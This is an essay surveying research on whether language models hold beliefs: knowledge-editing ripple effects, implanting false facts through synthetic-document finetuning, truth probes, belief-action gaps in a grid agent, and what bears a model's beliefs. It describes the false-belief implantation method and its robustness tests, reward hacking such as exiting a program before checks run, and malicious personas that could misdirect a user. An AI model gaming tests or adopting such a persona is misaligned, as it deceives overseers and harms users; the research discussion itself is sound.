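Early evidence suggested that language models store separate copies of a fact in their weights for different tasks. Editing methods can change a single association, such as making a model say that the capital of France is Rome. The model should then also place the French parliament and the foreign embassies in Rome. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), by Roi Cohen and others, tested prominent methods on consequences like these and found that they often failed to make the related changes. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) was still working on the problem.

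In 2023, Lukas Berglund and others described a related failure they called the reversal curse. A model that had learned a fact in one direction often couldn't use it in the other. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 per cent of the time. Models could reverse a fact if it was in the prompt. In 2024, Olga Golovneva and others got much better results on such reversals by also training models on text in reverse order.

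The outside reviewer's account of how models recall facts suggests an explanation. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", the name works as a key that retrieves much of what the model has stored about him, including basketball and Chicago. An entry stored under a celebrity's name doesn't help a model that starts from the mother's name. Training on reversed text would then work by adding a second entry under the mother's name, as we would expect if models store facts in several copies.

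But a failed edit might be better evidence about the editing method than about the model. If a method changes only what the model retrieves for one combination of words, it may not change a state that other tasks also use.

### Implanting a false fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared three ways of making a model accept something false, such as that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. They described a world in which each false fact was true, with supporting details and consequences. They used 24 false facts of four kinds:

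- events after the model's training data ended, which nothing it had learned contradicted;
- false versions of recent events that the data did cover;
- subtle technical falsehoods, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself with methane from the air;
- egregious falsehoods, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

The first method put the fact in the prompt, using the most effective of 20 prompts that Claude wrote. The second, AlphaEdit, edited the weights directly, one short claim at a time. The third, synthetic document finetuning, trained the model further on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents written as if the fact were true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Most of the experiments used Llama 3.3 70B.

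To measure generality, Slocum and colleagues gave the model tasks in which the implanted fact mattered indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven, answering questions about safety in bakery kitchens, and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. To measure robustness, they told the model that its recent training had included something false, asked it to find the errors in a text that agreed with the fact, and had another model argue against the fact over four turns. To compare inner representations, they trained probes on 200 ordinary true and false statements. An implanted fact passed if the probe classified the false version as true and the true version as false.

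| Method | Use in related tasks | Robustness | Standard truth probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Good, except for egregious facts | Poor | Looks true for most facts |
| Direct editing | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Synthetic documents | Good, except for egregious facts | Good, except for some egregious facts | Looks true for most facts |

Asking a model to reason for longer had almost no effect on facts it had learned from synthetic documents. The model also did not seem to be pretending. When Slocum and colleagues told an unedited model to pretend that a fact was true, it did well on direct questions but much worse when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning.

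A stricter test gave a less favourable result. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and added 20 facts that they had not implanted. They trained probes to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 subjects at a time, then tested them on the one left out. The probes still detected most of the implanted falsehoods, missing only those about events after the training data and three of the five about earlier events. The model may nevertheless have believed the falsehoods that the probes detected. The invented documents contained more words of surprise than ordinary text, and the probes may have picked up traces of that. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) raises a similar doubt about truth probes in general, which may track how coherent or likely a statement is.

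*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) sensibly concludes that nobody should assume that implanting a belief has worked. For example, the model with the false law of gravity used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems. But it could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it, so the new law had not simply replaced the old one.

### Where the old association survives

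A belief should also affect what someone learns from later experience. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested this with reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in a test, for example by ending its program before any checks run. Models that learn to do this in training often start behaving badly in other ways. Earlier work found that this other bad behavior doesn't appear if the training prompt says that hacking is acceptable.

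Jose and Stastny tried to implant the same message beforehand, with about 56,000 synthetic documents. Their model then passed tests like those of Slocum and colleagues, approving of reward hacking when asked directly, in related tasks and when challenged. But after it learned to hack, it scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misalignment across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models not trained on the documents. Putting the message in the prompt during training still worked.

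As a control, they implanted a link between reward hacking and ethical views previously unrelated to it. Models that then learned to hack did adopt those views. Implanting therefore seems to create new associations but not override old ones, perhaps because the documents leave the old association intact somewhere. Jose and Stastny suspect instead that the documents strengthened the link between hacking and misbehaviour. If so, the failure is a side effect of the documents and is little evidence about copies.

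### One record or many

Slocum and colleagues' variations on their method provide some of the best evidence on how models store a fact. A model they trained on 40,000 paraphrases of a single description did about as well on direct questions as one trained on varied documents, but it was much worse at using the fact elsewhere. A model can evidently learn to give the new answer without changing whatever its other tasks depend on. Varied documents might prevent this by correcting many separate copies of the fact, or by making it easier to change one shared state than to learn a separate answer for every context.

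Two findings favour the second explanation. First, the documents looked like ordinary published text, but the fact also influenced code and practical tasks with tools, which were quite different. Second, very restricted training was enough. Slocum and colleagues normally trained additions to the weights that could change each matrix in 64 independent directions. Additions limited to one direction per matrix did much worse after one pass through the documents, but worked well after ten. Such a limited change seems unlikely to correct a separate copy of the fact for every task, though it could correct a few copies because it affects several matrices.

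Putting a false fact in the prompt avoids the problem of what training may have copied. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained one model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each fact in a marked place at the start, and then put a new false fact in that place. On simple questions, the model acted on the new fact without mentioning the prompt 9 per cent of the time before training, 65 per cent after training on 100 other facts, and 86 per cent after training on 10,000. It also used new facts in estimates and questions about consequences, for most kinds of fact nearly as often as models trained on the particular fact, but it abandoned them more easily when challenged.

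Training never included these facts, so it can't have stored a separate copy of each one for every task. All the uses must depend on the one sentence in the prompt. But this is better evidence of a shared source than of a shared inner state, because the model might reread the sentence for each task instead of forming a single state from it.

Both readings may be right, but about different stages of the same process. The reversal curse suggests that a model's weights can store one fact several times, with each copy retrieved by a different cue. The country swaps suggest that once a model has retrieved a concept, many later computations use the same activity. The network's structure is consistent with this, since in the middle layers the directions that the Jacobian lens finds affect the next stage of processing roughly ten times as much as random directions do. A model could therefore have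 a decoupled representation of France whenever it is dealing with France, and still fail to retrieve a fact it knows when a question reverses the order in which it learned that fact.

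## From what a language model represents to what it decides

Most of the tests so far compared a language model's answers to questions. A sceptic could object that answering questions is a single behaviour, however many subjects the questions cover. A vervet that hides from an eagle moves differently from one that prepares to fight, but a language model only produces text. Even an agent that books a hotel does it by writing a request that another program carries out.

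No language model can have a decoupled representation if we count all text as one response, and nearly all of a model's states are decoupled if we count every new sentence as a new response. It is more useful to count responses as different when the same information should lead to different verdicts. Suppose a travel assistant has reason to think there is a 20 per cent chance that today's ferry isn't running. If a traveller asks about the ferry, the assistant should say that it is probably running. But if somebody offers a bet that wins 9 pounds if the ferry isn't running and loses 1 pound if it is, the assistant should accept, because the average gain is 0.2 × 9 − 0.8 × 1 = 1 pound. And if being stranded would cost the traveller 300 pounds, the assistant should recommend paying 20 pounds for a seat on the bus. An assistant that had only learned to repeat that the ferry is probably running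 would answer the question correctly but turn down the bet and the seat.

An assistant with tools could also reserve the seat itself. The request is still text, but the booking costs money and the bus company sends back a result. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* suggests that we may need actions like this to find out what a model believes. We usually trust a person's actions over her words when the two conflict, but when a chatbot contradicts itself, we have only its conflicting statements to compare.

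We also often don't know which goals to pair with a supposed belief. We can infer an animal's beliefs from its behaviour because we can usually guess that it wants food, safety or a mate. If an assistant recommends the bus on a day when the ferry is running, it may have a false belief about the ferry, or it may have a true one and be trying to sell bus tickets.

Context makes the problem worse. When instructions told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, the researchers found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They concluded that the instructions had probably changed its beliefs about itself. When the instructions were less plausible, such as that it was a Secret Service agent guarding documents under the White House, telling it to stop role-playing almost always got it to identify as Gemini again.

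An experimenter can avoid part of the difficulty about goals by telling the model to pursue different goals and checking whether its choices are consistent with the same belief under each one.

### One number behind sixteen answers

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) did this with nine models and three kinds of problem. The models judged from a short profile whether a patient had chronic kidney disease. They read transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players try to discover who among them is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a certain player was one. They also read descriptions of social science experiments and judged which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

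Smolin and Wilder used 500 cases of each kind and asked 16 questions about each case, each in a separate prompt. One question asked for a probability as a number, and two asked the model to choose from five levels of likelihood. Another asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The remaining twelve asked for decisions on stated terms. Four gave a probability at which the model should act, four offered a bet, and four specified how much worse one mistake was than the other.

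Smolin and Wilder matched the terms of the screening decisions to those of the bets. As with the baboon's decisions about stealing and fighting, if missing a sick patient is r times as bad as screening a healthy one, the model should screen when the probability of illness is above 1/(r + 1). The same threshold applies to a bet that wins r points if the patient is ill and loses 1 point otherwise. They set r to 2, 4, 9 and 19, which gives thresholds of 33.3, 20, 10 and 5 per cent.

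They then tried to explain all 16 answers about a case with one hidden number, z, between 0 and 1, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief. For each yes-or-no decision, they assumed that

logit Pr(act) = a + b × logit(z),

where the logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. The numbers a and b belong to the question and stay the same for every case. Since b must be positive, a higher degree of belief always makes acting more likely. The model is equally likely to act or not when z equals logit⁻¹(−a/b), so this is the threshold it actually follows, whatever its instructions were.

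To see how this works, suppose that z is 0.15 for a certain patient and b is 3, and that the model's actual threshold is the stated one. The formula then simplifies to

odds of acting = (odds of z ÷ odds of the threshold)³.

The odds of z are 0.15/0.85, or about 0.176. A threshold of 10 per cent has odds of 1 to 9, or about 0.111. The ratio of the first odds to the second is 1.59, and its cube is about 4, so the model screens the patient with odds of 4 to 1, or 80 per cent of the time. A threshold of 20 per cent has odds of 0.25. The ratio is then 0.71 and its cube is 0.35, so the model screens the patient 26 per cent of the time.

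| Stated threshold | Matching bet | How often the model acts when z is 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Win 19 or lose 1 | 97% |
| 10% | Win 9 or lose 1 | 80% |
| 20% | Win 4 or lose 1 | 26% |
| 33.3% | Win 2 or lose 1 | 4% |

If b were 10 instead of 3, the model would screen the patient 99 per cent of the time at the 10 per cent threshold and 3 per cent of the time at the 20 per cent threshold. A large b means the model follows its threshold consistently.

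An observer can also infer z from the model's decisions. If the model screens a patient at a threshold of 10 per cent but not at 20 per cent, z is probably between the two. The model should then accept the bet that wins 9 points and decline the one that wins 4. Smolin and Wilder tested predictions of this kind on cases they hadn't used to fit the formula. They estimated z from the three answers about likelihood and predicted the 13 decisions, then estimated z from the decisions and predicted the answers.

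For the strongest models, the predictions had a concordance of about 0.8 to 0.95. This means that, given two cases in which the model responded differently, the predictions put them in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The predictions also accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers (R²). Weaker models were much less predictable. Adding a second hidden number or allowing a more complicated relation between z and the answers made almost no difference. For the best models, using only the probability they stated as a number preserved more than 90 per cent of the predictive performance above chance.

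In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder used the formula to predict answers to a kind of question it had not been fitted to. They fitted it to two of the three ways of stating the terms, such as thresholds and costs, and predicted the answers to the third, in this case bets. They also fitted it to two of the three subjects and predicted decisions about the third, and then combined the two tests. The ranking of cases remained nearly perfect for the strongest models, with an R² of roughly 0.6 to 0.8, but accuracy fell considerably for weaker models.

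Weaker models were often also inconsistent in how strong a belief they required before acting. For instance, they tended to need a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that wasn't presented as a bet. Smolin and Wilder note that this could be risk aversion. Such a model may still have a stable estimate of the patient's health, because a single estimate could lead to different decisions if the thresholds differ. The effect was largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds they compared in detail.

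### Coherent behaviour without a known inner state

These results resemble a successful outcome devaluation experiment. The model's judgement about the patient stays the same when the stakes change, and its decisions change to suit the new stakes. But in all twelve decisions with stated terms, missing the event is a worse mistake than a false alarm. A shared estimate would most need to be accurate if it also had to guide decisions where a false alarm is worse, and the experiment doesn't include any.

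A hidden number that predicts a model's behaviour may also not correspond to any single state inside the model. The model answered each question in a separate run, so no one set of activations produced all 16 answers. At most, the runs could have formed similar states, because they used the same weights and description of the patient. Most of the prompts also asked the model to reason before answering. It might have written that the chance of disease was about 15 per cent and then compared it with the threshold, in which case the decision depended on a number in the text. Smolin and Wilder say that strong models came closer to behaving this way, though not necessarily by restating the same probability each time.

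Coherence doesn't require robust tracking either. If a model judged the risk of kidney disease only by a patient's age, it would give older patients a higher probability of disease, screen them more often and accept more bets that they were ill. One number per patient would predict all these answers very well, even though the model relied on a single cue.

Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs if attributing them successfully predicts its behavior, so they can take the results as strong evidence that the best models have beliefs about these cases. Realists also need to know how the model produces its decisions. Goldstein and Levinstein treat a model's inner representations and its dispositions to act as separate questions. An agent may represent the information it needs and still not act on it.

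### The belief-action gap

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such failures in gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. The agent had to move through a 9 × 9 grid drawn in text, collect a key, go through a locked door and reach a goal. At every step it saw the whole grid and was told whether it had the key, but it had no record of its earlier moves. It wrote out its reasoning before moving left, right, up or down. The main analysis covered 3,194 decisions from 200 attempts.

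Okcu and colleagues estimated the agent's beliefs by training probes on its activations at the end of the prompt and at the end of the reasoning. The probes read the agent's location, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Together, they gave a probability for every possible state of the game. The researchers also made the agent choose a move straight after the prompt, so they could compare its decisions before and after reasoning.

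They estimated what the agent valued by working backwards from its moves, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. They calculated a value for each state from the agent's activations in that state, and adjusted the calculation until the states the agent tended to move towards had higher values. The belief-action gap is the difference between the expected value of the best available move, given the estimated beliefs, and the expected value of the move the agent made.

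Suppose the probes give a 70 per cent chance that the agent is in square A and a 30 per cent chance that it is in square B. Moving up leads to a state worth 2 if the agent is in A and 0 if it is in B, and moving right leads to a state worth 1 if it is in A and 3 if it is in B. The expected value is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 = 1.4 for moving up and 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6 for moving right. If the other two moves are worse and the agent moves up, the gap between its move and the best one is 0.2. An agent that knew its square could expect 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 = 2.3, which is 0.7 more than the best move gives without that knowledge. Okcu and colleagues count this 0.7 separately because it comes from uncertainty, not from a failure to act on beliefs.

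Reasoning reduced the average gap from 0.467 to 0.268. The gap also fell among decisions for which every probe was right, and among states that the probes hadn't seen in training. Yet the probes became less accurate. For new states, their best guess at the agent's location was within one square of the truth 95.5 per cent of the time before reasoning and 60.8 per cent afterwards. The value of certainty rose from 0.214 to 0.314. By these measures, the agent's moves fitted its beliefs better after reasoning, even though its picture of the grid had become less precise.

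But the picture may not have become less precise. The later probes read only the last three tokens (words or parts of words) of the reasoning, just before the agent stated its move. By then the model might no longer have needed its exact location, and it could still look back at the grid in the prompt. Like any probe, they may also have read information that the agent didn't use.

The inferred values have problems too. They predicted only 29.2 per cent of the agent's moves in new states before reasoning and 45.2 per cent afterwards, while random guessing among the four moves would get 25 per cent right. Okcu and colleagues fitted the values separately for the two conditions, so the gap may have shrunk partly because the later moves were easier to describe as pursuing some goal. An agent that habitually moved right would also seem to value whatever lay to its right, so its gap could be small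 even if its beliefs had no effect on its moves.

A further experiment avoids some of these doubts. Okcu and colleagues used activations recorded in a four-room grid to predict either the agent's own moves or the best possible moves. They correctly predicted 45.4 per cent of the agent's moves and 96.0 per cent of the best ones. Good moves are more regular and so easier to predict, but the difference suggests that the activations contained much of the information needed to play well and that the agent often failed to use it.

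### Walking into a wall it could report

The clearest examples are three decisions in which the agent tried to move into a wall. When Okcu and colleagues showed the model the same grid and asked whether the square in that direction was a wall, it correctly answered yes each time. But three cases are very few, and the question may have led the model to identify a wall that it hadn't identified when it chose its move.

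Habit may explain some of these failures. Without reasoning, the agent favored some of the four directions much more strongly than it did with reasoning. As with Adams's overtrained rats, a strong tendency to make one response could have kept the agent from using what it knew. Reasoning would then help by giving other information time to affect the choice.

Okcu and colleagues followed this process by interrupting the reasoning at many points and making the agent choose a move. On average, the move it eventually made had a probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter. The agent typically settled on its move about halfway through. Its preferred move changed several times before that, but its answers to questions about the key, the door and the surrounding walls hardly changed. Only 14 of the 682 changes in preferred move came with a change in whether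 any of these answers was correct.

This is some evidence that its changes of mind were not corrections to what it believed about the grid. But the questions covered only the agent's immediate situation. It could have changed its beliefs about the grid in other ways, such as by discovering that a route was a dead end or that another was shorter, without changing any of its answers.

They then changed the reasoning itself. When they gave the agent the first part of its reasoning from a different decision, it usually preferred the move from that decision, with an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move that belonged to the grid in front of it. Adding one sentence in favour of the agent's second choice often changed its preference. The preference changed every time when the agent assigned a probability below 0.7 to the move it would eventually make, and 62.5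 per cent of the time when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preference in fewer than one case in ten.

Editing the activations had much less effect. A probe on the last 12 tokens of the reasoning so far could predict fairly well how decided the agent was. But adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in only 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction. Replacing all the activations at those tokens with ones from another decision produced that decision's move in at most 20.8 per cent of cases.

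The agent's inner states still matter, because its written reasoning can affect a choice only through activations. The agent could also still draw on the earlier text, which the edits had left unchanged, and the edits targeted the choice of move, not a belief about the grid. Nobody has yet run the kind of test on this agent that Li and others ran on Othello-GPT, which here would mean changing its representation of a wall and checking whether it starts to avoid an open square. Until someone does, the experiment mainly shows that information in one place can be easy to read but hard to use for control.

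These failures are compatible with the coherence that Smolin and Wilder found. Their questions required one judgement and one decision, whereas the grid required a route of many steps. Okcu and colleagues also tested only one small model. Coherence increased with capability in Smolin and Wilder's study, so a stronger agent might have a much smaller gap.

### Two answers competing during reasoning

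An earlier study, *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026), did find that changing activations during reasoning affected the answer. The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B questions along with misleading claims, and the models reasoned before giving a final answer. One prompt asked where a man had worked and stated that it was London, although the model had already learned that it was Paris.

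To measure which answer dominated during the reasoning, they took the activation at a given layer and position and inserted it into a separate run of the model, in place of the last word of "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then mentioned London, they counted London as present at that layer and position. An answer's dominance is the proportion of layers and positions at which it is present. Subtracting the false answer's dominance from the true answer's gives a score that is positive when the true answer dominates.

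The score depended on how the prompt presented the false answer. Gemma's median was 0.34 when the prompt mentioned the false answer in a neutral sentence and −0.35 when the prompt stated it as fact. Attributing the claim to an encyclopaedia gave −0.40, compared with −0.22 for an anonymous Reddit post. Llama's scores moved in the same directions but by less.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues then strengthened the state for the answer that the model hadn't chosen. Across both models and two tasks, this shifted the model towards that answer in 66.7 to 85.4 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. They counted shifts even when the model's final answer stayed the same, so the experiment shows that these states influence the choice, but not how often they determine it.

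It is also doubtful whether the measure detects belief. Someone can have London in mind without believing that the man worked there. Averaging over the whole reasoning removes passing mentions, but London could stay in mind for reasons other than belief. Gemma scored −0.49 when instructed to treat the user's statements as authoritative, and −0.01 when instructed to trust its own knowledge. A person who agreed to answer as if the man had worked in London might also think about London throughout, while still believing that he had worked in Paris.

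The study's last experiment is more relevant to decoupling, though it was designed to test for a proposed indicator of consciousness. The researchers gave each model 30 questions labelled 1, 2 or 3 according to how dominant one answer had been, without explaining the labels, and asked it to label new questions. Gemma was right 39 to 48 per cent of the time and Llama 34 to 54 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. When the researchers inserted a state for the false answer on factual questions, Gemma labelled that answer "high" 47 per cent of the time, up from 17 per cent. The same kind of state therefore had a second use, since it affected a rating of the model's own activity as well as an answer, although the models weren't very good at these ratings.

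### What holds the belief

If a language model has beliefs, it isn't obvious what has them. Suppose one traveller tells an assistant that the ferry is running, and another, in a separate conversation, tells it that the ferry isn't. Both conversations use the same weights. If the believer is the trained model, it believes two contradictory things at once and can't discover the conflict.

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, uses the term "quasi-beliefs" to leave open whether they are real beliefs. He attributes them to something tied to a single conversation, and Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, explain why. A trained model is an abstract object that doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves too differently in different contexts to have one coherent set of beliefs. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because a company may process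 one message in New York and the next in Texas, and the same chip may work on many conversations at once. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025) reach a similar conclusion from interpretationism. They attribute beliefs and desires to the model as it runs in a particular conversation, because those attributions help us predict what it does there.

Smolin and Wilder tested how much a model's probabilities depend on the conversation. They had two models reason about each of 30 cases per subject in five separate runs, then asked for a probability five times after each run's reasoning. Typically, about half of the variation in a case's probabilities depended on which run they came from. In a related test, answers predicted one another better when they followed the same reasoning, but answers that followed different reasoning usually still predicted one another to some extent. So the model's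 weights seem to give its conversations similar starting beliefs, which then diverge.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that anything capable of having beliefs lasts through a conversation. He thinks only the transcript and the similarity of the weights link one step to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model also keeps activations from earlier tokens and draws on them as it continues. In Llama 3 70B, the computation at the 101st token can draw on each of the previous 100 tokens through 8 channels in each of 80 layers, for a total of 64,000 links. Keeling and Street (2026) also disagree with Birch in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, but they attribute mental states to the character that the model simulates.

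The difference matters when a company switches a conversation to another model partway through. Chalmers thinks the same quasi-agent continues, because the new model takes over the conversation. Beckmann and Butlin think one mind replaces another, because the new model can't use the old one's activations and has to build its own from the transcript. If the old model had planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit", the plan may be lost. But if the traveller has written that the ferry isn't running, the new model will read the same sentence and probably form a similar state. So whether a belief survives the switch seems to depend on whether the transcript contains the evidence for it.

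Beckmann and Butlin also consider personas, which are stable sets of values and traits that a model can adopt. Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can give a model a generally malicious persona. Long conversations about a model's own experience can lead it to adopt a persona that claims to be conscious. In a small experiment with Qwen 3 32B, they started from a conversation of this kind and asked the model ten times who it was. It called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. They then moved its stored activations from earlier replies back towards its usual assistant persona, without changing the text, and it called itself a language model every time.

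Beckmann and Butlin think the believer might be a persona. There could be a separate mind for each stretch of a conversation in which one persona is active, or a single mind for each persona a model can adopt, present in every conversation where that persona appears. If every conversation with the usual assistant belongs to one mind, the two travellers are again talking to a believer with contradictory beliefs. They don't find this decisive, and compare it to a person who believes different things at different times because of different experiences. But a person can remember yesterday's belief and notice that it conflicts with today's, while the two conversations have no such connection.

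The running conversation seems the best candidate for what holds beliefs about the ferry. A belief must be able to combine with other beliefs, and what one traveller says can combine only with the rest of that conversation and with what the weights already store. General knowledge, such as that ferries don't sail in storms, is available in every conversation, so attributing it to the model does less harm, though the model still uses it only when it is relevant to a conversation.

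A persona may affect what the system wants more than what it represents. If the travel assistant became malicious halfway through a conversation, it would still have access to what the traveller had said about the ferry, and might use that information to send her to an empty harbour. The same state would then guide helpful advice under one persona and harmful advice under another, which is close to what Papineau's motivational test requires.

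This division would fail if changing the persona also changed what the model treats as true. Beckmann and Butlin cite research by Andrew Lampinen and others in which a direction that separated true claims from false ones followed the current persona. But *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* reports that playing a historical figure left a model's representations of truth largely intact, while training that made it broadly malicious changed them more. A model that is only playing a part may therefore keep its beliefs and act on different aims, but a deeper change of persona may alter both.
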